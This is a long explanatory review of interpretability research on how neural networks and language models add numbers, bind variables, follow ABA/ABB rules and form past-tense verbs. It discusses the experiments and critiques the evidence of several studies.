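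The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line, or the slice of the circle around it. But the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre itself, which lies on every line. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The scores reflect this weakness:

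clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 5 and frequency 1, the two algorithms give these scores to the correct answer, 2:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Zhong and colleagues ran two tests to distinguish the algorithms. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the network with fixed attention, as expected from the pizza formula, but not in the ordinary network. The researchers also measured how a small change to each number's vector affected the scores. If a network uses only the sum of the two vectors, changing either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

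They then reduced the number vectors to a single circle, which removed the contribution of other frequencies. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences. With one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Many networks fitted neither description, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for whether their number vectors form a circle, and some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The strictness of the test may partly explain this discrepancy.

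Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms in practice. They examined all the hidden units with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time. The input to such a unit is approximately:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Training sets the shifts φ and ψ. If φ equals ψ in every unit of the group, the units respond only to the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two shifts vary independently, the group keeps information about both angles.

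Across hundreds of networks trained with either kind of attention, the shifts were nearly always close to equal. In a model that Zhong and colleagues released as an example of the clock, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in one group's inputs. These inputs filled a disc, as they did in a pizza model. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

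This is strong evidence that the hidden units in the two kinds of network receive similar information. But a shared disc does not by itself explain the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between their two main examples.

A more abstract description covers both the clock and the pizza because it doesn't specify how a network combines the two angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single one out. The number of frequencies needed grows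 only with the logarithm of p.

### Rearranging five objects

The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member and can always be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on this and other groups and proposed that the networks all use a general version of adding angles.

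Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues argued that a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. In their main network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the product in the larger family raised the error from almost zero to 7.55.

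In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest family, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They argued that hidden units instead test where particular objects end up.

Suppose that a unit tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to some intermediate place, and the second must then move whatever is there to place 5. The unit can check this with two numbers:

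| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if the first rearrangement moves the object here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input if the second moves an object from here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two intermediate places match, the inputs sum to zero. Any other total rules out a move from place 1 to place 5. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and final places identifies the rearrangement. The sets of rearrangements that such a unit treats alike are called *cosets*.

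In 228 networks, over 99% of the hidden units responded at least somewhat alike within cosets, and most did so almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues also changed the function the units apply to their totals. The original function turns negative totals into zero, so a unit gives the same output for a negative total as for a match. When they used the absolute value instead, which keeps the two distinct, the networks' error fell. The coset account predicts this improvement, but Stander and colleagues see no reason to expect it if the units multiply matrices.

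Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) weakened this argument in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction. They also found that both earlier groups had described individual units correctly. Each unit's weights came from a single family of matrices and took the same value throughout a coset.

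The two properties fit together because the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors inside the network. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix shuffles the vectors as the corresponding rearrangement shuffles the objects. The hidden units work with pairs of these vectors, and the units' combined output is highest for the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step largely unexplained, and the coset account did not specify how the units' outputs combine.

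Wu and colleagues tested how complete an explanation was by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding, so a good explanation should provide a high guarantee with less work. On 100 networks, their program took about a third as long as running every input. It guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the others. A program based on the coset account alone guaranteed 0% for all of them.

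For many of the failures, they found specific ways the network departed from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because the program may have made poor use of a partly correct explanation.

### How language models add

Researchers trained all these networks on a single task. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three pretrained language models. They asked the models to add whole numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

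This is ordinary addition, without a modulus, but the models' vectors for numbers also contained circles. The circles repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and another component increased steadily with the size of the number. Together they form a generalised *helix*, like a spiral staircase where height and position around the spiral both help represent the number. The numbers 27 and 37 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers because they have the same last digit.

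Kantamneni and Tegmark patched GPT-J's activations to find out whether it used the helix. They gave the model one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with that of another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The real vector raised it by up to 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21, and one from the nine directions that captured the most variation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no relevant effect.

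Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later feed-forward layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. Other methods, including a version of the pizza algorithm, could also produce a helix for the sum, so the evidence does not establish that the model uses the clock algorithm.

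They contrast their account with that of Nikankin and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic by using specific hidden units to carry out many heuristics, rather than by following a definite algorithm. The two accounts may be partly compatible. For example, a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 provides a partial heuristic, but it could also be detecting the position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers.

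The evidence that the models use a single method is incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important hidden units with values from formulas based on the helix, this preserved only about 75% of the performance. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The researchers accept that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. Models such as Gemma 2, which read each digit as a separate token, must also combine the digits somehow.

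Ablation could help distinguish the accounts. Removing the units behind one heuristic should mainly affect the sums that heuristic covers, while damaging a step that all additions share should cause errors across the whole range.

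## Networks that learn variables and identity rules

The modular addition networks could add pairs of numbers they had not seen together, but not numbers missing from their training data. A rule with a variable should not have this limitation. English speakers can add -ing to any verb stem, even one they have just made up, such as "outgorbachev". In *Relations between Variables* (2001), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that many neural networks cannot learn to generalise this way.

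### Trained on even numbers, tested on odd ones

Marcus treats "progressive = stem + ing" as a relation between two variables. The relation copies any stem, so a new stem has a new progressive, which nobody can produce by recalling an earlier answer. The simplest relation of this kind is *identity*, where the output is the same as the input.

Suppose a learner sees four binary numbers, each paired with itself: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. People asked what goes with 1111 usually answer 1111. But the training numbers are all even, so they all end in 0, and 1110 fits the data equally well. When Marcus trained a small network with a hidden layer on even numbers only, it generally answered 1110.

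An invented version without a hidden layer shows why. It has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and all weights and thresholds start at 0. With the training procedure of the 1986 past-tense network, a single pass through the four numbers is enough to get them all right. The thresholds end at 0, and the weights are as follows:

| Output unit | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | From input 4 | Total for 1111 |
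|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1, on |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, on |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1, on |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, off |

Input 4 was never on, so its weights stayed at 0, like those of the unused inputs in the rule-of-78 network. Output 4 never had to come on, and what the other outputs learned about copying did not affect it.

Marcus calls this *training independence*. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure for networks with hidden layers, has the same property. It multiplies each weight change by the activation of the unit the connection comes from, so the weights from an input that is always 0 never change. The output units share the hidden units, but the weights from the hidden units to each output are still trained separately.

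Experience with a digit in another task doesn't help either. Marcus trained a second network with an extra input that set whether it should copy a number or invert it by swapping 1s and 0s. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers but to copy only the even ones. It still could not copy 1111, although the last digit had often been 1 during inversion.

The argument applies to networks that use several units for one variable and adjust each weight from local information. One is Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network, which predicts the next word of a sentence and has a separate unit for each word. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", but it did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

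Marcus's argument does not cover a network that represents each variable with a single unit whose activation can be any number. Such a network copies every number if the weight between input and output is 1, and doubles every number if the weight is 2. Marcus says that this network, like one with many units whose weights copy every digit, implements a rule instead of eliminating it. He objects to how the usual networks learn, not to what networks can represent.

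The argument applies only partly to transformers, which came later. An attention head uses the same weights to copy a vector from one position to another, whatever the vector contains. But, as with the numbers in modular addition, training cannot find a useful vector for a token that never occurs in the training data. A transformer might therefore copy familiar tokens into unfamiliar places but fail on new tokens.

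### Following a chain of assignments

Programmers use variables by assigning them values and looking the values up later. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to do such lookups. A short program of the kind they used might be:

a = 4, c = 7, f = a, t = f, m = c, p = f, #p:

The last item is a query for the value of p. The network has to take three steps to find it, from p to f, f to a and a to 4. The assignments to c, t and m are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments and chains of one to four steps, with letters as variables and single digits as values. Wu and colleagues favoured long chains among the distractors too, so that the network could not succeed by picking the value of the longest chain.

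The network trained on 450,000 programs and learned in three phases, which recurred in runs from six random starting points:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Apparent method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

The second phase's shortcut works well because the first line always assigns a number, and long chains often start there. In this phase, accuracy was over 90% on programs whose answer was on the first line.

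To trace how the fully trained network finds a value, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the relevant chain and patched activations from the network's run on the altered program into its run on the original. They looked for patches that made the network answer with the new number.

In the short program above, their results suggest that the network would copy the 4 from "a = 4" to the "a" in "f = a", then to the "f" in "p = f", and finally to the query. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 did most of this copying. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses some components for different steps. But for chains of four steps, patching could not trace the value past the second line of the chain.

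The finished network also kept the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer often sent the number straight to the end of the program. Patching at that point changed the answer over 80% of the time throughout training. The shortcut explains why, on programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it was further down.

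Wu and colleagues then tested whether the network represents a variable's name separately from its numeric value. They reduced the activations entering layer 6 to 256 directions and selected the 10 that best predicted the number and the 26 that best predicted the name. Swapping only the 10 number directions between programs had the expected effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the 26 name directions did so 87.08% of the time.

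These swaps are better evidence than a picture of the activations. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes a transformer in which all mentions of a variable cluster tightly together, whatever the surrounding code. But the clusters appear in the 30 dimensions that a probe had selected for best distinguishing the variables, so some clustering is unsurprising.

A probe for the values of all the variables assigned so far was right at most 30.87% of the time. The network therefore seems to fetch the values it needs without keeping a complete table of them. But it might instead spread such a table over several positions, where this probe could not read it.

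The network satisfies much of Marcus's definition. It binds values to variables, stores the two in largely separate directions and moves different values in the same way. It also handles new combinations, since leaving 10% of the letter-number pairings out of training made little difference. But every letter and digit appeared in training in its usual role, so the test did not cover the case Marcus's argument concerns, a letter the network has never seen.

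The network also did well on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. This suggests a general procedure, but a long chain leaves few lines for distractors. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, there were at most three wrong numbers to choose from. A 12-layer network also cannot take 13 steps at one per layer, so it must have combined steps or used some other cue.

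Language models trained on ordinary text may have a similar ability that they only partly use. According to *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), they follow chains of references only a short way by default, but training a small change to their weights lets them go further.

### Repeating the first item or the second

In 1999, Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables that followed one of two patterns. Some infants heard ABA sequences, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB sequences. The infants then heard new syllables, and paid attention longer when these broke the familiar pattern. For example, infants used to ABA attended longer to "wo fe fe" than to "wo fe wo". Marcus took this as evidence that infants learn a relation between variables.

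Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models the same two patterns, made of randomly chosen tokens. The model saw two complete examples and had to finish a third. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head do this in turn:

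- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third item of each example with the first two and mark it as A or B.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether A or B comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, look up which token is A or B in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To find the first two types, they patched activations between prompts that follow different rules but have the same correct answer. This example uses ordinary words:

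| Run | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup tree cup | lamp fish lamp | door milk | door |
| ABB | tree cup cup | fish lamp lamp | milk door | door |
| ABA, with activations from ABB | cup tree cup | lamp fish lamp | door milk | milk, if the patch carries the rule |

The patched activations come from the last word of each complete example, which is the same in both prompts. If these activations encoded only words, the patch should change nothing. "Milk" is not the answer to either original prompt, so a shift towards "milk" means that the patch carried information about the rule. Patching single heads in early layers caused this shift, as did patching heads in middle layers at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words.

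Ablation supported the account. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only after almost every head was gone.

They also compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. If a head represents variables, its outputs should be alike whenever the variable is the same, and if it represents tokens, whenever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the actual similarities correlated with each prediction:

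| Output of | Variables | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads do not completely separate an item's role from its content, because their outputs also reflect the token. However, a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set. Part of the output therefore represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably only approximates the proposed steps.

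The main tests distinguish only two rules, so the signal the heads pass on may mean only "repeat the first item" or "repeat the second". That would still fit Marcus's definition, because the model copies whatever is in the slot, but it would require nothing more abstract than a position within the example.

Yang and colleagues found the three stages in all nine models that could do the task with ten examples. Four GPT-2 models did poorly at the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when Llama completed analogies between letter strings or words. But for the word analogies, a head's importance on one task did not reliably predict its importance on another, and some of the correlations were negative. So these results do not establish that the A of one task is the same internal item in another, as a symbol would be.

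*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that circuits of this general kind can be interpreted directly as forms of symbol processing. This is reasonable for the copying step, because the random token sequences are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training text. But each token had appeared there many times, so the experiment tests new combinations of tokens but not new tokens. To test new tokens, researchers could give such a model an artificial token vector, as Kim and Lee did for "a" and "an", and see whether it copies that too.

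### Moving a rule from one prompt to another

If the middle heads carry a rule without its tokens, their activations should still work when patched into a prompt that shares no tokens with the one they came from. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this on three smaller models. With one complete example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got 60% of ABA prompts right. Patching in the activations of its symbolic induction heads from a ten-example prompt raised this to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, activations from prompts with unrelated tokens had only 69% and 52% of the effect of those from prompts with shared tokens, so the heads in these models apparently carry the rule mixed with information about particular tokens.

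Wessel also gave Gemma prompts with only the first two items and no examples. These prompts do not indicate which rule to follow, and Gemma completed the ABA pattern 1% of the time. This rose to 56% after she patched in the activations of 16 of its 208 attention heads from an ABA prompt with ten examples. Given the same two items but activations from an ABB prompt, Gemma repeated the second item instead.

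A related test used a *function vector*, which makes a model perform a task when added to its activations. Yang and colleagues had found that the heads most involved in producing such vectors were largely the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86. Wessel's vector for ABA raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When she ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The model therefore has an intermediate state that specifies the rule and a later step that applies it to the tokens at hand, which is the kind of correspondence Pinker and Prince asked for.

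### What the training data have to contain

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. The last position represented the two candidate tokens in separate directions, and the later layers rotated these directions according to the rule so that the output weights could read the correct token. Networks can therefore learn different mechanisms for applying a rule, even on the same task.

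They measured the rule signal as the average difference between activations on ABA and ABB prompts at the third item, then added this difference to the activations on a new prompt. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network switched to the other rule's answer.

| Rules | Tokens in the vocabulary | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 500 or more | close to 100% |
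| 10 | 100 | 95% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when accuracy first reached 95%. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules could therefore complete new prompts without a rule signal that worked across tokens. These networks developed such a signal only after much longer training.

One experiment closely resembles Marcus's copying and inverting test. During training, each token occurred only as A or only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary succeeded. Networks can therefore sometimes handle a familiar token in an unfamiliar role.

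The same was true of a network without attention, whose flip rate was 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens. This network is not a clear counterexample to Marcus, although it is a multilayer network with many units per variable, trained by backpropagation. In the networks that Marcus analysed, each unit had to learn separately. This one looks up the same vector of 64 numbers for a token in every position, and uses the same vectors to score the possible answers, so what it learns about a token as A can carry over when the token appears as B.

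Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. They removed several features of the transformer with little effect, but every network they tested kept the shared token vectors. Their experiments therefore do not show that a network without these vectors would learn the rule.

Another of their results fits Marcus's argument well. Networks trained on 200 prompts, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, learned those prompts but failed on new ones, and their flip rate was near zero. Li and Webb count this as an effect of low diversity, but each prompt contains four different tokens, so the training data included at most 800 of the 10,000. Most of the tokens in the test were new to the networks, and they could not copy them.

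## The parts of a language model that produce the past tense

In the ABA and ABB tasks, the answer was always a token from earlier in the prompt, so a model could succeed by copying. A model that continues "Today they walk. Yesterday they" with "walked" has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt. Since 2023, researchers have looked for the parts of language models that produce such past-tense forms.

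### One vector for many verbs

*Early decoding* scores the vocabulary after each earlier layer of a transformer, as if the model stopped there, using the same method the model normally applies after its final layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used it to follow predictions through models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. On past-tense prompts, the present form of the verb became the top prediction first, and the past form overtook it in the last few layers. This switch came mainly from late feed-forward layers, which added much the same vector for every verb.

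The title refers to word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. In those vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding that step to "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how the same addition could produce the past tense of every verb. The model scores each word by multiplying the word's output vector by the model's running vector, number by number, and summing the products. The running vector is (2, −1) when the verb is "walk" and (−2, −1) when it is "go". A feed-forward layer then adds (0, 2) in both cases.

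| Word | Output vector | "Walk", before | "Walk", after | "Go", before | "Go", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| walked | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| go | (−1, −1) | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| went | (−1, 1) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Early decoding would give "walk" or "go" as the top prediction before the addition and "walked" or "went" after it. The added vector means something like "choose the past form" and contains nothing about the ending -ed. The output vectors store which form belongs to which verb.

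Merullo and colleagues tested whether the real vector works in the same general way. They took a vector that a feed-forward layer had added while GPT-2 was forming a past tense, and added it while the model processed prompts of random words, where nothing called for a past tense. The past forms of both regular and irregular verbs tended to move up the model's ranking.

So the vector seems to carry information that many verbs share. It may also carry other information, because activations hold many kinds at once. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that word arithmetic works well only within the part of a model's activations that represents meaning, because the rest represents things like spelling. A whole vector taken from one prompt may therefore include details that don't suit another.

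### The same task in English and Chinese

Chinese verbs have no past-tense form, so the Chinese for "yesterday I also visit" is correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used this difference to look for the parts of a bilingual model that only English needs. The model was Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese model with good results in both languages. They gave it prompts built on two templates:

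- Now I [present]. Yesterday I also [past].
- Yesterday I [past]. Now I also [present].

The Chinese prompts had the same structure, but the verb did not change form between the two sentences. Zhang and colleagues kept 62 verbs, all regular in English. Each English form and each Chinese translation was a single token.

When the "yesterday" sentence came last, Qwen gave the correct past form a higher probability than the present form for 96.77% of the English verbs. That form was the most likely token for only 58.06% of them. Chinese has no second verb form to compare, and the correct verb was the most likely token 25.81% of the time.

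Zhang and colleagues used *path patching* to find the important attention heads in English. They ran the model on a prompt from each template, replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured the change in the final scores. Researchers can then work backwards from the heads with the largest direct effect to the heads that feed them. The result depends heavily on the pair of prompts. These two prompts differ in both the tense required and the verb form already shown, so a head that raises the score of whichever form has not yet appeared could be mistaken for a tense head.

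Path patching was not possible in Chinese, because the two templates have the same answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the languages with another method, which calculates how much each head adds to the running vector and counts the head as active if that amount is above a fixed threshold. This method doesn't need paired templates, but it tends to pick up heads that many tasks use. In BLOOM, another multilingual model, head activity on two unrelated English tasks correlated at 0.48. Shared heads are therefore weak evidence that two languages share a grammatical mechanism, and heads active in only one language are more informative.

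In Qwen, both languages used many of the same early heads, but in layers 19 and 20 almost no heads were often active for Chinese. The researchers identified three groups of parts:

- The *copy heads*, 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 (the layer, then the head), raise the scores of all forms of the verb in the prompt. They are active in both languages. They also raise words that look similar or have related meanings, including opposites, so "copy" is a loose description.
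- The *past-tense heads*, 19.4 and 19.5, had the largest effect in path patching. They raise "was", "were" and other past-tense verbs that have nothing to do with the verb in the prompt. They also raise Chinese verbs followed by *le*, a particle that often marks a completed action. Head 19.4 is often active in English but not in Chinese.
- The late feed-forward layers, which Merullo and colleagues had already connected with the switch from present to past.

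### What happens when the parts are missing

Zhang and colleagues then ablated each group by setting its output to zero. In the table, a verb "moves up" when it rises in the model's ranking of all tokens.

| Parts removed | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads | correct past form almost unmoved, present form up 83 places | correct verb up 5 places |
| Copy heads | past forms down 142 places, present forms down 221 | verbs down 202 places |
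| Late feed-forward layers | past preferred to present: from 97.44% to 47.44% | correct verb ranked first: from 25.08% to 24.19% |

Without the late feed-forward layers, Qwen ranked the past form above the alternative about half the time, as random guessing would. The past form ranked first overall for 17.74% of verbs, down from 58.06% with those layers. In one example, "visited" dropped by one place and forms such as "visit" and "visits" moved towards the top, so the model still had the right verb but had lost the tense.

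The paper's baselines vary slightly. English accuracy is 96.77% in the description of the model and 97.44% in the ablation, and Chinese accuracy is 25.81% in one place and 25.08% in another. For English, 96.77% matches 60 of 62 verbs, but 97.44% of 62 is not a whole number. It would fit 76 of 78, so the ablation may have used a slightly different list. The removed layers are also listed as 20 to 24 in the text but 20 to 23 in a caption, and the caption's range fits a model with 24 layers numbered from 0. These inconsistencies don't change the finding of a 50-point drop.

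The past-tense heads had the largest effect in path patching, but removing them had little effect on the correct answer. Both results can hold because path patching measures the gap between the scores of the past and present forms. Suppose "walked" scores 15, "walk" scores 10 and every other token scores less than 14. If removing a head raises "walk" to 14, the gap shrinks from 5 to 1, but "walked" still ranks first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the present form. They also call the heads crucial for completing the English task, which is too strong because the model can still produce the correct answer without them.

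Without the copy heads, the model's top predictions were still mostly past-tense verbs, but not the right one. When the late feed-forward layers were removed instead, the model predicted the right verb in the wrong tense. This is close to the pattern Pinker and Prince asked for, in which damage removes one component at a time. Here the components are roughly the choice of verb and the past tense. Zhang and colleagues add that the separation is incomplete, because the heads' outputs still partly mix the verb's meaning with its tense.

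The Chinese result makes it unlikely that removing the layers simply broke the model, but it doesn't establish that the layers handle tense. The Chinese prompts already contain the answer, so the model only has to repeat it, whereas in English it has to retrieve a different token. The late layers might be necessary for any answer that the prompt does not contain. Merullo and colleagues found their additive mechanism only in tasks where the model had to retrieve something from its training, and not where it could take the answer from the prompt.

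English verbs that have the same form in the present and past tense could help show which explanation is right. In "Now I cut. Yesterday I also cut", the second verb is in the past tense, but the model can copy it from the first sentence. If the late layers supply the past tense, removing them should make competing forms such as "cuts" more likely. If the late layers only retrieve words missing from the prompt, removing them should make as little difference as it does in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues used only regular verbs, so they did not test this.

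English and Chinese also differ in much more than tense, so comparing only these two languages cannot show which difference matters. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages in models from five families, but they studied subject-verb agreement instead of tense. They patched each attention head and measured how far this restored the right verb form. The important heads were more alike among languages whose verbs change with the subject than between these languages and those like Chinese, whose verbs do not. English, which marks agreement only in forms like "she walks", resembled the inflecting languages more in those forms. This supports the idea that models reuse parts for the same grammatical operation across languages. The study patched only attention heads, so the role of the feed-forward layers remains open.

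### Knowing that the past tense is needed

A model must work out that a sentence needs the past tense before it can form one, and some studies of "past-tense" parts concern only this earlier step. *Past Tense Features*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, examines Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers, using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of fixed directions, called *features*, of which only a few are active at a time:

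activations ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes how researchers estimate the effect of patching each feature from gradients, which is much faster than patching them one by one. The LessWrong author ranked about 590,000 features in this way, using ten pairs of prompts such as these:

- While the teacher was talking, the student
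- While the teacher is talking, the student

The score was the total for 123 verbs in the past tense minus the total for the same verbs in the present tense. The author then kept the top features at their values from the "was" prompt and gave all the others their values from the "is" prompt:

share recovered = (score with chosen features − score with none) / (full model's score − score with none)

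About 1,000 features, or 0.17% of the total, were enough to bring this share to 1. That percentage makes the mechanism look more compact than it is, because most features are inactive on any particular text. With more features, the score exceeded the full model's. The author suspects that the set by then included the helpful features, while those that work against the past tense still had their values from the other prompt.

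In the early layers, the important features are active at "was" or "is". In layer 3, attention heads move information about the tense to the last position, where the model predicts the verb.

The author notes that the model could solve this task with a very simple heuristic: if the token "was" has appeared, prefer past-tense verbs. A present-tense clause between "was" and the missing verb would make this heuristic less reliable, but the author leaves that test for later. The score also treats all 123 verbs alike, and the prompt contains no verb to inflect. A part that raised every past-tense verb equally, much like Qwen's past-tense heads, would therefore score well without connecting "walk" to "walked".

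In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) looked for tense in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in eight languages. They added random noise to the parts of the input that carry tense, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the attention output around layer 16 of 32 did most to recover the correct verb. But each prompt contained a complete sentence, such as one ending in "and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off after "she". The model could copy "ate" from the first sentence, so the restored activations may have carried the verb itself instead of its tense.

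In a second experiment, strengthening selected features inside the model raised its accuracy on English fill-in-the-blank questions about tense by up to 11%. For example, the model might have to choose "barks", "barked" or "will bark" to complete a sentence about a dog yesterday, and it answered with a letter. This is evidence that the features influence the choice of tense. The model did not have to form "barked" itself, because the question supplied the word.

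In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched mainly for the attention heads that produce subject-verb agreement, as in "Alice walks" and "Alice and Bob walk", rather than tense. Twelve of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads reached 65% accuracy on the simplest sentences, close to the full model's 70%. The circuit grew to 55 heads for the past tense and 97 for irregular verbs, which Africa attributes to the memorised knowledge that irregular verbs require. But the paper's example for irregular verbs is the choice between "eats" and "eat", and "eat" adds -s like a regular verb. Africa acknowledges that the search ignored feed-forward layers and may have included unnecessary heads.

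### A rule or many stored pairs

Qwen's vocabulary contains "visit" and "visited" as separate items, so the model does not have to build one from the other. Its late feed-forward layers could store a separate entry for each verb, where the entry for "visit" produces "visited" and has no effect on "walk", or they could apply one operation to every verb. Removing whole layers would eliminate either mechanism, so the drop to 47.44% is consistent with both. As with addition in language models, removing smaller parts would be more informative, because losing a stored pair should affect only one verb.

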